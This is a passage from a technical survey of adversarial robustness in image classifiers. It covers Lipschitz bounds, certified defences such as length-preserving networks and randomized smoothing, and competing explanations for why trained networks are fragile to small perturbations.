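A layer with two values might double the first and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together the two layers leave every positive input unchanged. Ten such pairs in a row also leave it unchanged, though their bound is about a million. The product bound assumes that each layer receives the change it stretches most, but the layer before it may be unable to produce that change.

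ReLU and pooling add to the gap. The proof uses only the fact that they never enlarge a difference, but they often remove one. If a hidden value is negative both before and after a change, ReLU outputs zero both times, so the change has no effect on later layers. Pooling also removes a change to a value that stays smaller than another in its block.

In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Zou, Balan and Singh measured the gap on the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They compared the product of the norms with the spectral norm of the local matrix at 500 photographs. For a million random pairs of photographs, they also divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the photographs.

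| Measurement | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 2,510 | 9.67 trillion |
| Largest spectral norm of the local matrix | 1.44 | not measured |
| Largest ratio between two photographs | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| Same ratio with every ReLU removed | 0.091 | 1,100 |

Their copy of AlexNet takes pixel values from 0 to 255, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2013, only with each other. The true Lipschitz constant of AlexNet's convolutional layers is between 1.44 and 2,510. The last row shows the effect of removing ReLU, which raised the largest ratio about 12-fold in AlexNet and about 23,000-fold in GoogLeNet.

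The ratio between photographs is low because two photographs differ in thousands of ways at once, and few of those differences line up with a direction the network stretches strongly. An attacker chooses the direction, so the local figure of 1.44 is more relevant to attacks. It doesn't directly measure fragility, though, because the pattern that moves the hidden values furthest may not be the one that leads most directly to a different label. Zou and colleagues pushed 50 photographs along their most stretched directions until AlexNet changed its answer, which took an L2 change of very roughly 4 on the scale from 0 to 1. The 2013 search needed a smaller change, on another copy of the network.

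### Singular values of a convolution

The full matrix of a convolutional layer is far too big to analyse directly, but Sedghi and colleagues used its repeating structure to find a shortcut for convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution treats every position alike, so it can strengthen, weaken or shift a pattern of regular waves, but it can't change their frequency. With one input channel and one output channel, the singular values are the factors by which the convolution strengthens or weakens each frequency. All these factors can be calculated by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, to the kernel.

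For example, take the 2 by 2 kernel with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which detects places that are bright on the left and dark on the right. Uniform brightness gives zero everywhere, so one singular value is 0. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between +0.01 and −0.01, give +0.04 or −0.04 at every position, which is 4 times as large. No pattern grows by a larger factor, so the kernel's spectral norm is 4.

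With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The singular values of all these small matrices together are exactly those of the layer. For 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid, 3,136 matrices of 64 by 64 replace one matrix with 200,704 rows. By Sedghi and colleagues' formulas for the running time, this is roughly nine million times faster, and the method fits into two lines of Python. They also used it during training to keep the norms of a ResNet's layers below a limit. The network's error on CIFAR-10 test pictures fell from 6.2 to 5.3 percent, so limiting the norms need not reduce accuracy.

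### Why attention has no fixed bound

A vision transformer computes its mixing matrices from the image, so a list of fixed norms cannot describe it. Suppose again that there are two tokens, each a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. If the tokens are 0 and 10, attention weights them equally when it computes the new first token, which is therefore 5. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 shifts the weights and changes the result to 5.25, about 25 times the change in the input. If the second token is 100, the same step moves the result from 50 to 73.1, more than 2,300 times the change in the input, and this factor grows without limit as the second token gets larger.

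*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) on networks with known Lipschitz constants, traces the problem to the product of queries and keys. Because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, a given transformer's sensitivity on real images has a maximum, but the norms of its learned matrices do not give a useful bound on it. Researchers have replaced the product with a squared distance, whose bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows, or with a rescaled cosine. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer whose guarantees of this kind are as large as those for convolutional networks.

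### From a margin to a guarantee

Deciding exactly whether any perturbation of a given size changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. A Lipschitz constant gives a conservative answer with very little computation.

Suppose a perturbation r changes the logit of the chosen class by a and the logit of some other class by b. The gap between them shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, which is never more than √2 × √(a² + b²). The two sides are equal when one logit falls by exactly as much as the other rises. The square root of a² + b² is at most the length of the change in all the logits, which is at most L × ‖r‖. So the gap shrinks by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖, and the label cannot change as long as

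‖r‖ < margin / (√2 × L)

For the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1.5 and L is 14.1, so the guarantee covers every L2 change smaller than 1.5 / 20 = 0.075. This bound can't be raised, because the change of 0.0375 per pixel that makes the logits tie has an L2 size of 0.075.

For the mirror image, which has a margin of 4.5, the guarantee is 0.225, and the label changes at 0.325. The local matrix alone gave too high an estimate for this image, but the guarantee cannot be too high because it accounts for every unit that might switch on.

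AlexNet's bound gives a much less useful guarantee. With L at 790,000 and a margin of 10, it covers changes up to about 0.000009, or 1/440 of a single step in one pixel value. Sometimes the main problem is the network's own sensitivity rather than a loose bound. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture for which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, yet an L2 change of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero, so no method could guarantee more than about 0.07 for that network and picture.

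A guarantee of this kind means that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation of the stated size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

### Networks that preserve length

To get larger guarantees, researchers design networks to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the guarantee the margin divided by √2. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would produce such a network, but patterns in the weaker directions would fade from layer to layer. For example, dividing the matrix A by 2 leaves singular values of 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers, a pattern in the weaker direction has about a millionth of its original strength, so the network has lost that part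 of the image.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this. A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is its transpose and I is the identity. The squared length of Qr is then

(Qr)ᵀ(Qr) = rᵀQᵀQr = rᵀr

so Q preserves the length of every vector. Rotations and reflections are examples. All the singular values are 1, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying their norms introduces no slack.

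ReLU would discard part of the signal at every layer, so designers of these networks often use the absolute value instead, or a function that sorts values in pairs. A skip connection outputs x + f(x), which can double a change even if f never enlarges one, and eight such blocks could multiply it by 256. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library for these networks, replaces the sum with a weighted average of x and f(x). Its batch normalization subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread of the values, because dividing by a small spread enlarges changes.

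Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this keeps the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Another is to train an unconstrained matrix and pass it through a formula whose result is always orthogonal. In Boissin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, their default layer, which uses the second method, took at most 13 percent longer than an ordinary convolution.

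### One construction, step by step

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training step itself. Their network has no convolutions. Its values form a grid with many channels, and each block does the following:

1. Add a learned number at each position, to mark where it is.
2. Multiply the channel values at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down, wrapping around at the edges.
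4. Multiply by the transpose of R and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The added numbers cancel when we compare two pictures. The matrices preserve length, and so does the shift, which only rearranges values. The absolute value cannot enlarge a difference, so the whole block has a Lipschitz constant of 1. After the last block, the network replaces each channel with its L2 length over all positions, which cannot enlarge a difference either.

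A convolution of a single channel has few ways to preserve length other than shifting the picture. All its singular values have to be 1, so it cannot weaken any frequency. Averaging two neighbouring pixels, for instance, keeps uniform brightness but erases one-pixel stripes. Hu and colleagues state that the kernel must have a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This is true of kernels that are small compared with the picture, but not of all kernels. On a row of four pixels that wraps around, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length. Without the shifts, the network cannot relate one position to another before the final pooling, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

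During training, the program multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient that satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and the updated matrix is too. Calculating exp(A) exactly is slow, but updates to large networks are small, so I + A + A²/2 is usually close enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation changes a vector's length by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over many updates, so after each pass through the training set the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

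### Certified accuracy and what the constraint costs

The table gives LipNeXt's results in percent, with perturbation sizes in L2. The two ImageNet rows describe separate networks of the same design, each trained for one perturbation size.

| Test | Learned numbers | Clean | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
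| CIFAR-10, with generated training pictures | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network comes close to the 93.0 percent clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18, but it needs about 46 times as many learned numbers and extra generated training images. The loss of accuracy is much greater on ImageNet. The network trained to withstand small perturbations has about the same clean accuracy as AlexNet, with more than 30 times as many learned numbers, while ConvNeXt-Base reaches 84.1 percent with 88.6 million learned numbers.

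Part of the difficulty is that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot lower its loss by enlarging its weights, as an ordinary network can. If a picture is at an L2 distance of 0.5 from the nearest picture with another label, its margin cannot exceed 0.71. With two classes, softmax turns that margin into a probability of only 0.67, so the loss remains high however well the network separates the pictures. Designers therefore divide the logits by a small constant before softmax, or subtract an amount from the correct logit, so that training keeps widening the margin. Brau and colleagues note that stronger settings improve certified accuracy for large perturbations but lower clean accuracy. The two ImageNet networks show the same tradeoff, since the one trained for perturbations of size 1 is 16 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

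Larger networks and more training data can both raise certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues widened a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at size 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent and clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks, at 2,048 channels, did not change certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, a fourfold larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the small training set. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

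The proofs also depend on correct software. Boissin and colleagues tested a published activation function that was supposed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and found a constant of √2, because the code lacked a factor. Ten such layers would make a guarantee 32 times too large. Brau and colleagues describe another certifier whose flaws led it to certify a network as safe on 98.42 percent of MNIST pictures at an L2 size of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn about the usual way of estimating a spectral norm, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the guarantee too large. LipNeXt doesn't need such estimates, but it trains with low-precision 16-bit numbers, so its matrices are orthogonal only to that precision.

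### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee without restricting the matrices at all. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the label with the most votes. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, and p is more than half, no L2 change smaller than

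σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90 percent gives a guarantee of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and 99 percent gives 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x, and adding r to the image moves the whole cloud by r. The move does the most harm if a flat boundary at right angles to r separates the copies with the winning label from the rest. Then only the noise along r matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share p of the copies lies on the winning side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. If r is shorter than that, most copies stay on the winning side.

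The argument doesn't use the network's matrices, so it works for transformers as well. Brau and colleagues show that it is still a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the share of votes for a class at picture x, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which comes from the noise alone.

The network must still recognise pictures under heavy noise, since a σ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Current systems first pass each copy through a denoiser taken from an image-generating diffusion model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates some of the noise wrongly and returns pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They retrained the classifier on the noise patterns that disrupted it most. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, instead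 used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each picture. The table compares the two methods' certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, by the L2 size of the change to the image.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made denoiser and classifier, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| The same, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
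| σ chosen for each picture (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Retrained classifier, σ = 0.5 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for size 1 | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The main trade-off, shown in the first two rows, is that more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, no picture can be certified against a change of size 2.0, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies supports a guarantee of only about 1.6. Choosing σ separately for each picture is a compromise between the two settings, and on ImageNet the better of the two fixed settings beats it at every size in the table.

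Smoothing is far ahead of LipNeXt on ImageNet, where it can use a large classifier and a denoiser that others have already trained. On CIFAR-10 the results are closer. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8 percent at a size of 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 55.8 percent at the smaller size of 0.42, but their clean accuracy is lower, at 75.2 percent compared with 92.7 percent for LipNeXt.

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their method on only 100 ImageNet pictures. At size 1.0 it certified 64 of them, against 59 for a classifier retrained on ordinary random noise, a difference of just five pictures. Samples are small because smoothing is slow. Sun and colleagues took an average of 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 noisy copies. At that rate the full test set would take about 39 hours. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one forward calculation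 per picture. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, found such networks about 600 times faster than smoothing at labelling every pixel of a street scene.

A certificate from smoothing also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program can't run the network on every possible noisy copy. It estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, usually set so that the chance of error is at most 0.1 percent per certificate. Hu and colleagues consider even this too high for security-critical uses. Lowering it requires more noisy copies or a smaller guarantee.

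Even the largest of these guarantees cover only modest changes. An L2 size of 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each pixel value by about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps per value allows L2 sizes of up to 6.1. The changes that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches had an average L2 size of about 2.5, and at that size Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 38 percent of their test pictures.

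## Which image patterns trained networks are sensitive to

Singular values and Lipschitz constants limit how strongly a network can respond to a small change, but they don't explain why training produces matrices that respond so strongly to patterns nobody can see. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The faint patterns may be real clues to the label. They may lie in directions along which photographs hardly vary, so training does little to correct the weights there. The network may rely on only a small part of what distinguishes the classes. Or its hidden layers may represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

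### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are real clues to an image's class. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over images x. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within some limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile.

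Suppose each of a picture's 3,072 values averages 0.51 in class A and 0.49 in class B, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Classifying by a single value is right only 54 percent of the time, but classifying by the sum of all the values is wrong less than once in ten million pictures. Lowering every value by 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255, gives a typical picture of A the sum of a typical picture of B. The sum is therefore a very accurate but fragile feature. The standard loss does not distinguish fragile features from robust ones, so networks trained with it use both.

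To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, pick another class and change the picture slightly, so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Give the altered picture the new class as its label. A dog altered towards "cat" still looks like a dog, but its label is now "cat".
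4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the new class was random, so what a person sees in a picture gives almost no information about its label. A harder version used a fixed rule, such as moving every class to the next one on the list. Every dog then has the label "frog", and a network that learned from the visible dogs would get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing, according to the original results quoted in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). The network must have learned from something in the faint changes that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

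In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network made robust by training on perturbed pictures. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjusted pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats this comparison with the same outcome. The training method was the same for both sets of adjusted pictures, so part of the fragility comes from what the training pictures contain.

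### What the relabelled pictures teach

Some of the accuracy may come from ordinary, visible features, because the small changes also add weak traces of them. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that these robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random labels. This explanation is much weaker under the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong label.

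Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that another trained network had labelled wrongly, and it still learned to classify normal pictures. The wrong labels carried some of what the first network had learned. Wallace treats both this result and the relabelling experiment as cases of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. This weakens the argument that the altered pictures contain natural features because a new network can learn from them. But when the labels are random, the information has to be in the altered pixels, and it has to help with classifying real photographs.

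Nakkiran showed that networks learn nothing useful from some adversarial examples. An ordinary attack changes an image in small steps that push the network towards a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran's version also pushes ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, towards the correct label. The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet. Its last two columns describe a new network trained on altered pictures whose labels have all been moved to the next class.

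| Limit and attack | Fools the original network | Fools a separately trained network | New network agrees with correct labels | New network agrees with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity 8/255, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

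With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learns the visible rule (dogs are "frogs") and gets almost no labels right. The altered pictures fool the original network almost every time but contain hardly anything another network can use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

In a response printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that bugs exist. They had claimed only that useful but fragile features cause some adversarial examples, which would remain even if every bug were fixed. Nakkiran's article does not refute this claim, and Nakkiran had to add a special term to the attack to avoid useful features. The experiments do not show what share of the fragility comes from those features.

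Nakkiran also objects that any collection of pictures has fragile features by this definition, because every robust feature has a fragile twin that agrees with it on all real pictures and differs only on pictures that never occur. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the idea it was meant to capture. The twins still matter, because a network may learn one of them instead of the robust feature.

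### Boundaries tilted along directions in which pictures hardly vary

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described how this could happen. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, u and v. In one class u is 1, in the other u is −1, and v is always 0. The rule "is u positive?" labels every picture correctly, and an attacker has to change u by 1 to reach the boundary. The rule "is u + 10v positive?" also labels every picture correctly, because v is 0. But a change of length 0.1, nearly all in v, is enough to reach its boundary.

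Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, because extra weight on v turns the boundary until it runs almost alongside the data. They measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. In the example, the smallest successful change equals the cosine of this angle, so it falls from 1 with no tilt to 0.1 at 84 degrees, while accuracy stays at 100 percent. The weights (60, 0, −60, 0) tilted the left-or-right classifier in the same way, making it fragile without changing its training loss.

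Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which leaves a lot of room for tilting. Training can cause a classifier to tilt because, in a finite training set, small variations in v will match some of the labels by chance, and the classifier can fit those labels by putting a large weight on v. Tanay and Griffin tested this with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, by varying the penalty on large weights (regularisation). With a strong penalty, the classifier came close to the rule of picking the class with the nearer average. With a weak penalty, it overfitted the training pictures by tilting, and much smaller changes defeated it.

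The 2013 experiments on MNIST fit this pattern. Szegedy and colleagues trained three single-matrix classifiers with increasingly strong weight penalties. The average distortion needed to defeat them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but their test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. The higher error suggests that the tilt was at least partly useful, although the strongest penalty also shrinks weights that the classifier needs.

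Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for flat boundaries, and they call their picture of the data a severe oversimplification. The changes that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine-grained noise, a difference the linear case doesn't explain. They take this to mean that deep networks have a stronger form of tilting, but they did not measure the angle in a deep network. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers some indirect support. Training on perturbed pictures brought a network's adversarial examples closer to the set of realistic images, and stronger attacks during training brought them closer still. The paper conjectures that such training removes the tilt.

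The relabelling experiment is harder to explain on this account. If the tilt came only from chance variation in one training set, a network trained on the relabelled pictures should do no better than guessing on new photographs, but it did do better.

### Fragile solutions that gradient descent prefers

A network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile feature. Nakkiran made CIFAR-10-sized pictures that were either all black (−1) or all white (+1), added random noise of up to 0.1 to each value, and gave a tenth of the pictures the wrong label. A linear classifier that separates dark pictures from light ones withstands any change of up to 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer ResNet on 10,000 of the pictures until it matched 99.9 percent of the labels. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped the network's classification of almost every test picture.

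After one pass through the training set, the network was still robust. To fit the wrong labels as well, it then had to separate white pictures labelled "white" from white pictures labelled "black". These differ only in their noise, so the network's output had to change very steeply in response to tiny differences. The network lost its robustness only when the training set had both noise and wrong labels. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, so something similar may happen in networks trained on it, but this experiment doesn't show how much it contributes to their sensitivity to small changes.

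Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that training can produce a fragile network even when every label is correct. Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Gradient descent with very small steps produces a network that small changes to an image can defeat, although a robust network that fits the same images exists.

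A simpler calculation shows how large the difference can be. It uses 100 training pictures with 3,072 values each, all of length √3,072 and perpendicular to one another, half in each class. A linear classifier trained from zero forms a single row of weights by adding the pictures of one class and subtracting those of the other. An attacker can therefore exploit the contributions of all 100 pictures with one change, and a change of length √(3,072/100), or about 5.5, is enough to move a training picture to the boundary. A ReLU network could instead have one hidden unit per training picture, with a bias that keeps the unit at zero unless the match is at least half of a perfect one. No change shorter than √3,072/2, or about 28, can then switch off the right unit or switch on a wrong one.

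*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists two extensions of the proof. Spencer Frei and others replaced the single pictures with clusters of pictures whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Odelia Melamed and others studied pictures confined to a few dimensions. In their setting, training cannot remove the part of the random starting weights that is perpendicular to every picture, so the network's output still changes when an image is altered in those directions.

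Most photographs share brightness and smooth areas, so they are not perpendicular to one another, and modern networks have far more than two layers. The proofs therefore show that gradient descent can favor a fragile solution, but not whether it does so on photographs for the same reason.

### A decision that uses only part of the difference

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Gao and colleagues compare the network with an ideal classifier. Their first theorem concerns d artificial training pictures, each with d values drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each picture is its own class, and they assume that the network gives it a score of exactly 1 for that class and exactly 0 for every other class.

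The ideal classifier picks the nearest training picture. With high probability, any two of these random pictures are at least about √(2d) apart, so a change to one of them must cover at least half that distance, about 39 for d = 3,072, to alter the classifier's answer.

The proof treats the network as a single matrix. The row for class i must give 1 for picture i and 0 for the other d − 1 pictures, so it is perpendicular to all the others. In d dimensions, only one such direction is left. The score for class i therefore depends only on picture i's component along that direction. The picture's length is about √d, but this component is a single draw from the bell curve, typically about 1. An attacker can bring the score down to 0 by removing this small component, and a slightly larger change also raises another class's score to 1.

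Gao and colleagues calculate the larger change with a QR decomposition, which writes the matrix of training pictures as a product QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R has zeros below its diagonal. The last diagonal entry of R is the component of the last picture that no combination of the other pictures can reproduce. The length of the whole change is at most the sum of three entries of R, whose average sizes add up to about 2.9 for any d. For pictures with 3,072 values, a change of about 3 defeats the network, while the ideal classifier tolerates a change of 39.

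They call this feature compression, because the network compresses a difference spread over d directions into one or two. They add that both classifiers tolerate random changes roughly √d times as large as chosen ones, so this gap cannot explain the fragility.

The result depends heavily on having as many training pictures as pixel values. With half as many pictures (1,536), and weights only in the directions the pictures span, similar algebra gives a tolerance of about 28, compared with 39 for the ideal classifier. The severe compression appears when a linear classifier must fit exact scores for so many unrelated pictures that almost no free directions remain. Real training differs because photographs in a class resemble one another and no training program requires scores of exactly 1 and 0. The theorem mentions a nonlinear step, but the proof leaves it out.

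A later theorem in the paper covers 2ᵈ pictures in just two classes. Each picture is a sum of d random patterns, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last pattern determines the class. A linear network with exact scores must ignore the other signs, so it can use only the part of the last pattern that is perpendicular to all the others. The network's predicted tolerance, as a fraction of the ideal classifier's, is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole pattern.

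Gao and colleagues tested this with d = 12 and linear networks of 3,000 hidden units. Of 50 trained networks, 20 labelled every training picture correctly, and 18 of those had weights that pointed close to the predicted direction. For these 18, the predicted fraction averaged 0.328, and the measured fraction, which is the cosine of the angle between the trained weights and the last pattern, averaged 0.365. The agreement is less impressive because these averages leave out the networks that did not point in the predicted direction. In a separate list of ten runs with perfect training accuracy, one had a predicted fraction of 0.07 and a measured one of 0.78. That network's weights used most of the pattern, so perfect training accuracy did not require the compression.

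ReLU networks gave similar figures on the same kind of data, about 0.33 for d = 12. For d = 17, Gao and colleagues also tested actual attacks, which succeeded with a change 15 percent as long as the last pattern, as predicted from the angles. On MNIST, they erased part of a 7 until it read as a 1, and took half the distance between the two pictures as the change a person would need to see a different digit. Across five digits, successful attacks required between 25 and 82 percent of that distance, so the networks were not very fragile. For one digit, the theory predicted 35 percent, but the attack required 82 percent.

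The ImageNet test used four pairs of photographs, each matching an English springer with the Afghan hound photograph closest to it in L2 distance. Attacks on an Inception-ResNet-v2 network had to change the image by 6 to 8 percent of half the distance between the two photographs, while the theory predicted 3 to 8 percent. In the worst case, the predicted change was less than half the actual one. All four attacks had almost the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which may reflect the attack's step size more than the photographs.

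A bigger problem with the comparison is that two photographs of dogs differ in pose, background and lighting as well as breed, so the distance between them is probably much greater than the smallest change that would turn one breed into the other. For three of the pairs, the cosine between the network's gradient and the difference between the photographs averaged 0.002 to 0.003 in absolute value, close to the typical value of about 0.002 for two unrelated directions among the roughly 268,000 values of such a picture. A classifier that correctly ignored pose and background would also have a small cosine.

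Calling feature compression the "root cause" goes further than these tests can support. If a score changes in a straight line, geometry guarantees that the smallest successful change divided by the ideal one equals the cosine. A match between the two therefore confirms that the network is close to linear, but doesn't show what made the cosine small. A causal claim would need an experiment that makes a network use more of the difference between classes, changes nothing else, and increases its robustness. It would also need an explanation of why ordinary training on photographs produces the small cosine. Gao and colleagues say that their analysis still has to be extended to more general data, networks and training, and their two-page conference version has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

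### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in the hidden layers. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden values, and superposition means a layer represents more features than it has hidden values. For example, a layer with two hidden values can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Setting one feature to 1 then lowers the reading for each of the other two by 0.5. If only one feature is present at a time, ReLU replaces these negative readings with zero and the interference does no harm.

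An attacker can make many small interferences add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The change to the image would look like noise, because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether networks with more superposition are more vulnerable to attack. They used small networks, following a design by Nelson Elhage and others, that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden values and then try to reconstruct all 100. Such a network uses more superposition when its inputs are sparse, meaning that most features are zero most of the time. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present in each input from all to a tenth. An attack of a fixed relative size did more damage as superposition increased,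 except for a dip in vulnerability where features had formed pairs that point in opposite directions.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this result alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. In a second experiment, the researchers used the same sparsity levels but trained on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. The new networks were more robust and had fewer features per hidden value. In the networks the researchers compared in detail, the interference between features was about half as strong as before. Many of the robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must also matter.

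For ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a network more robust changes its superposition, because they know of no way to change superposition in a ResNet directly and see whether its robustness changes. They took ResNet-18 networks trained against perturbations of different sizes and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's hidden values from a few features at a time. The reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They say they cannot think of another reason for the better reconstruction, but a robust network may respond to fewer patterns, as the account based on fragile features predicts, and this would leave less to reconstruct.

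In another test, a strong attack on a ResNet-18 raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single gradient-sign step raised it only to 128. The larger increase is consistent with the strong attack working through many features at once.

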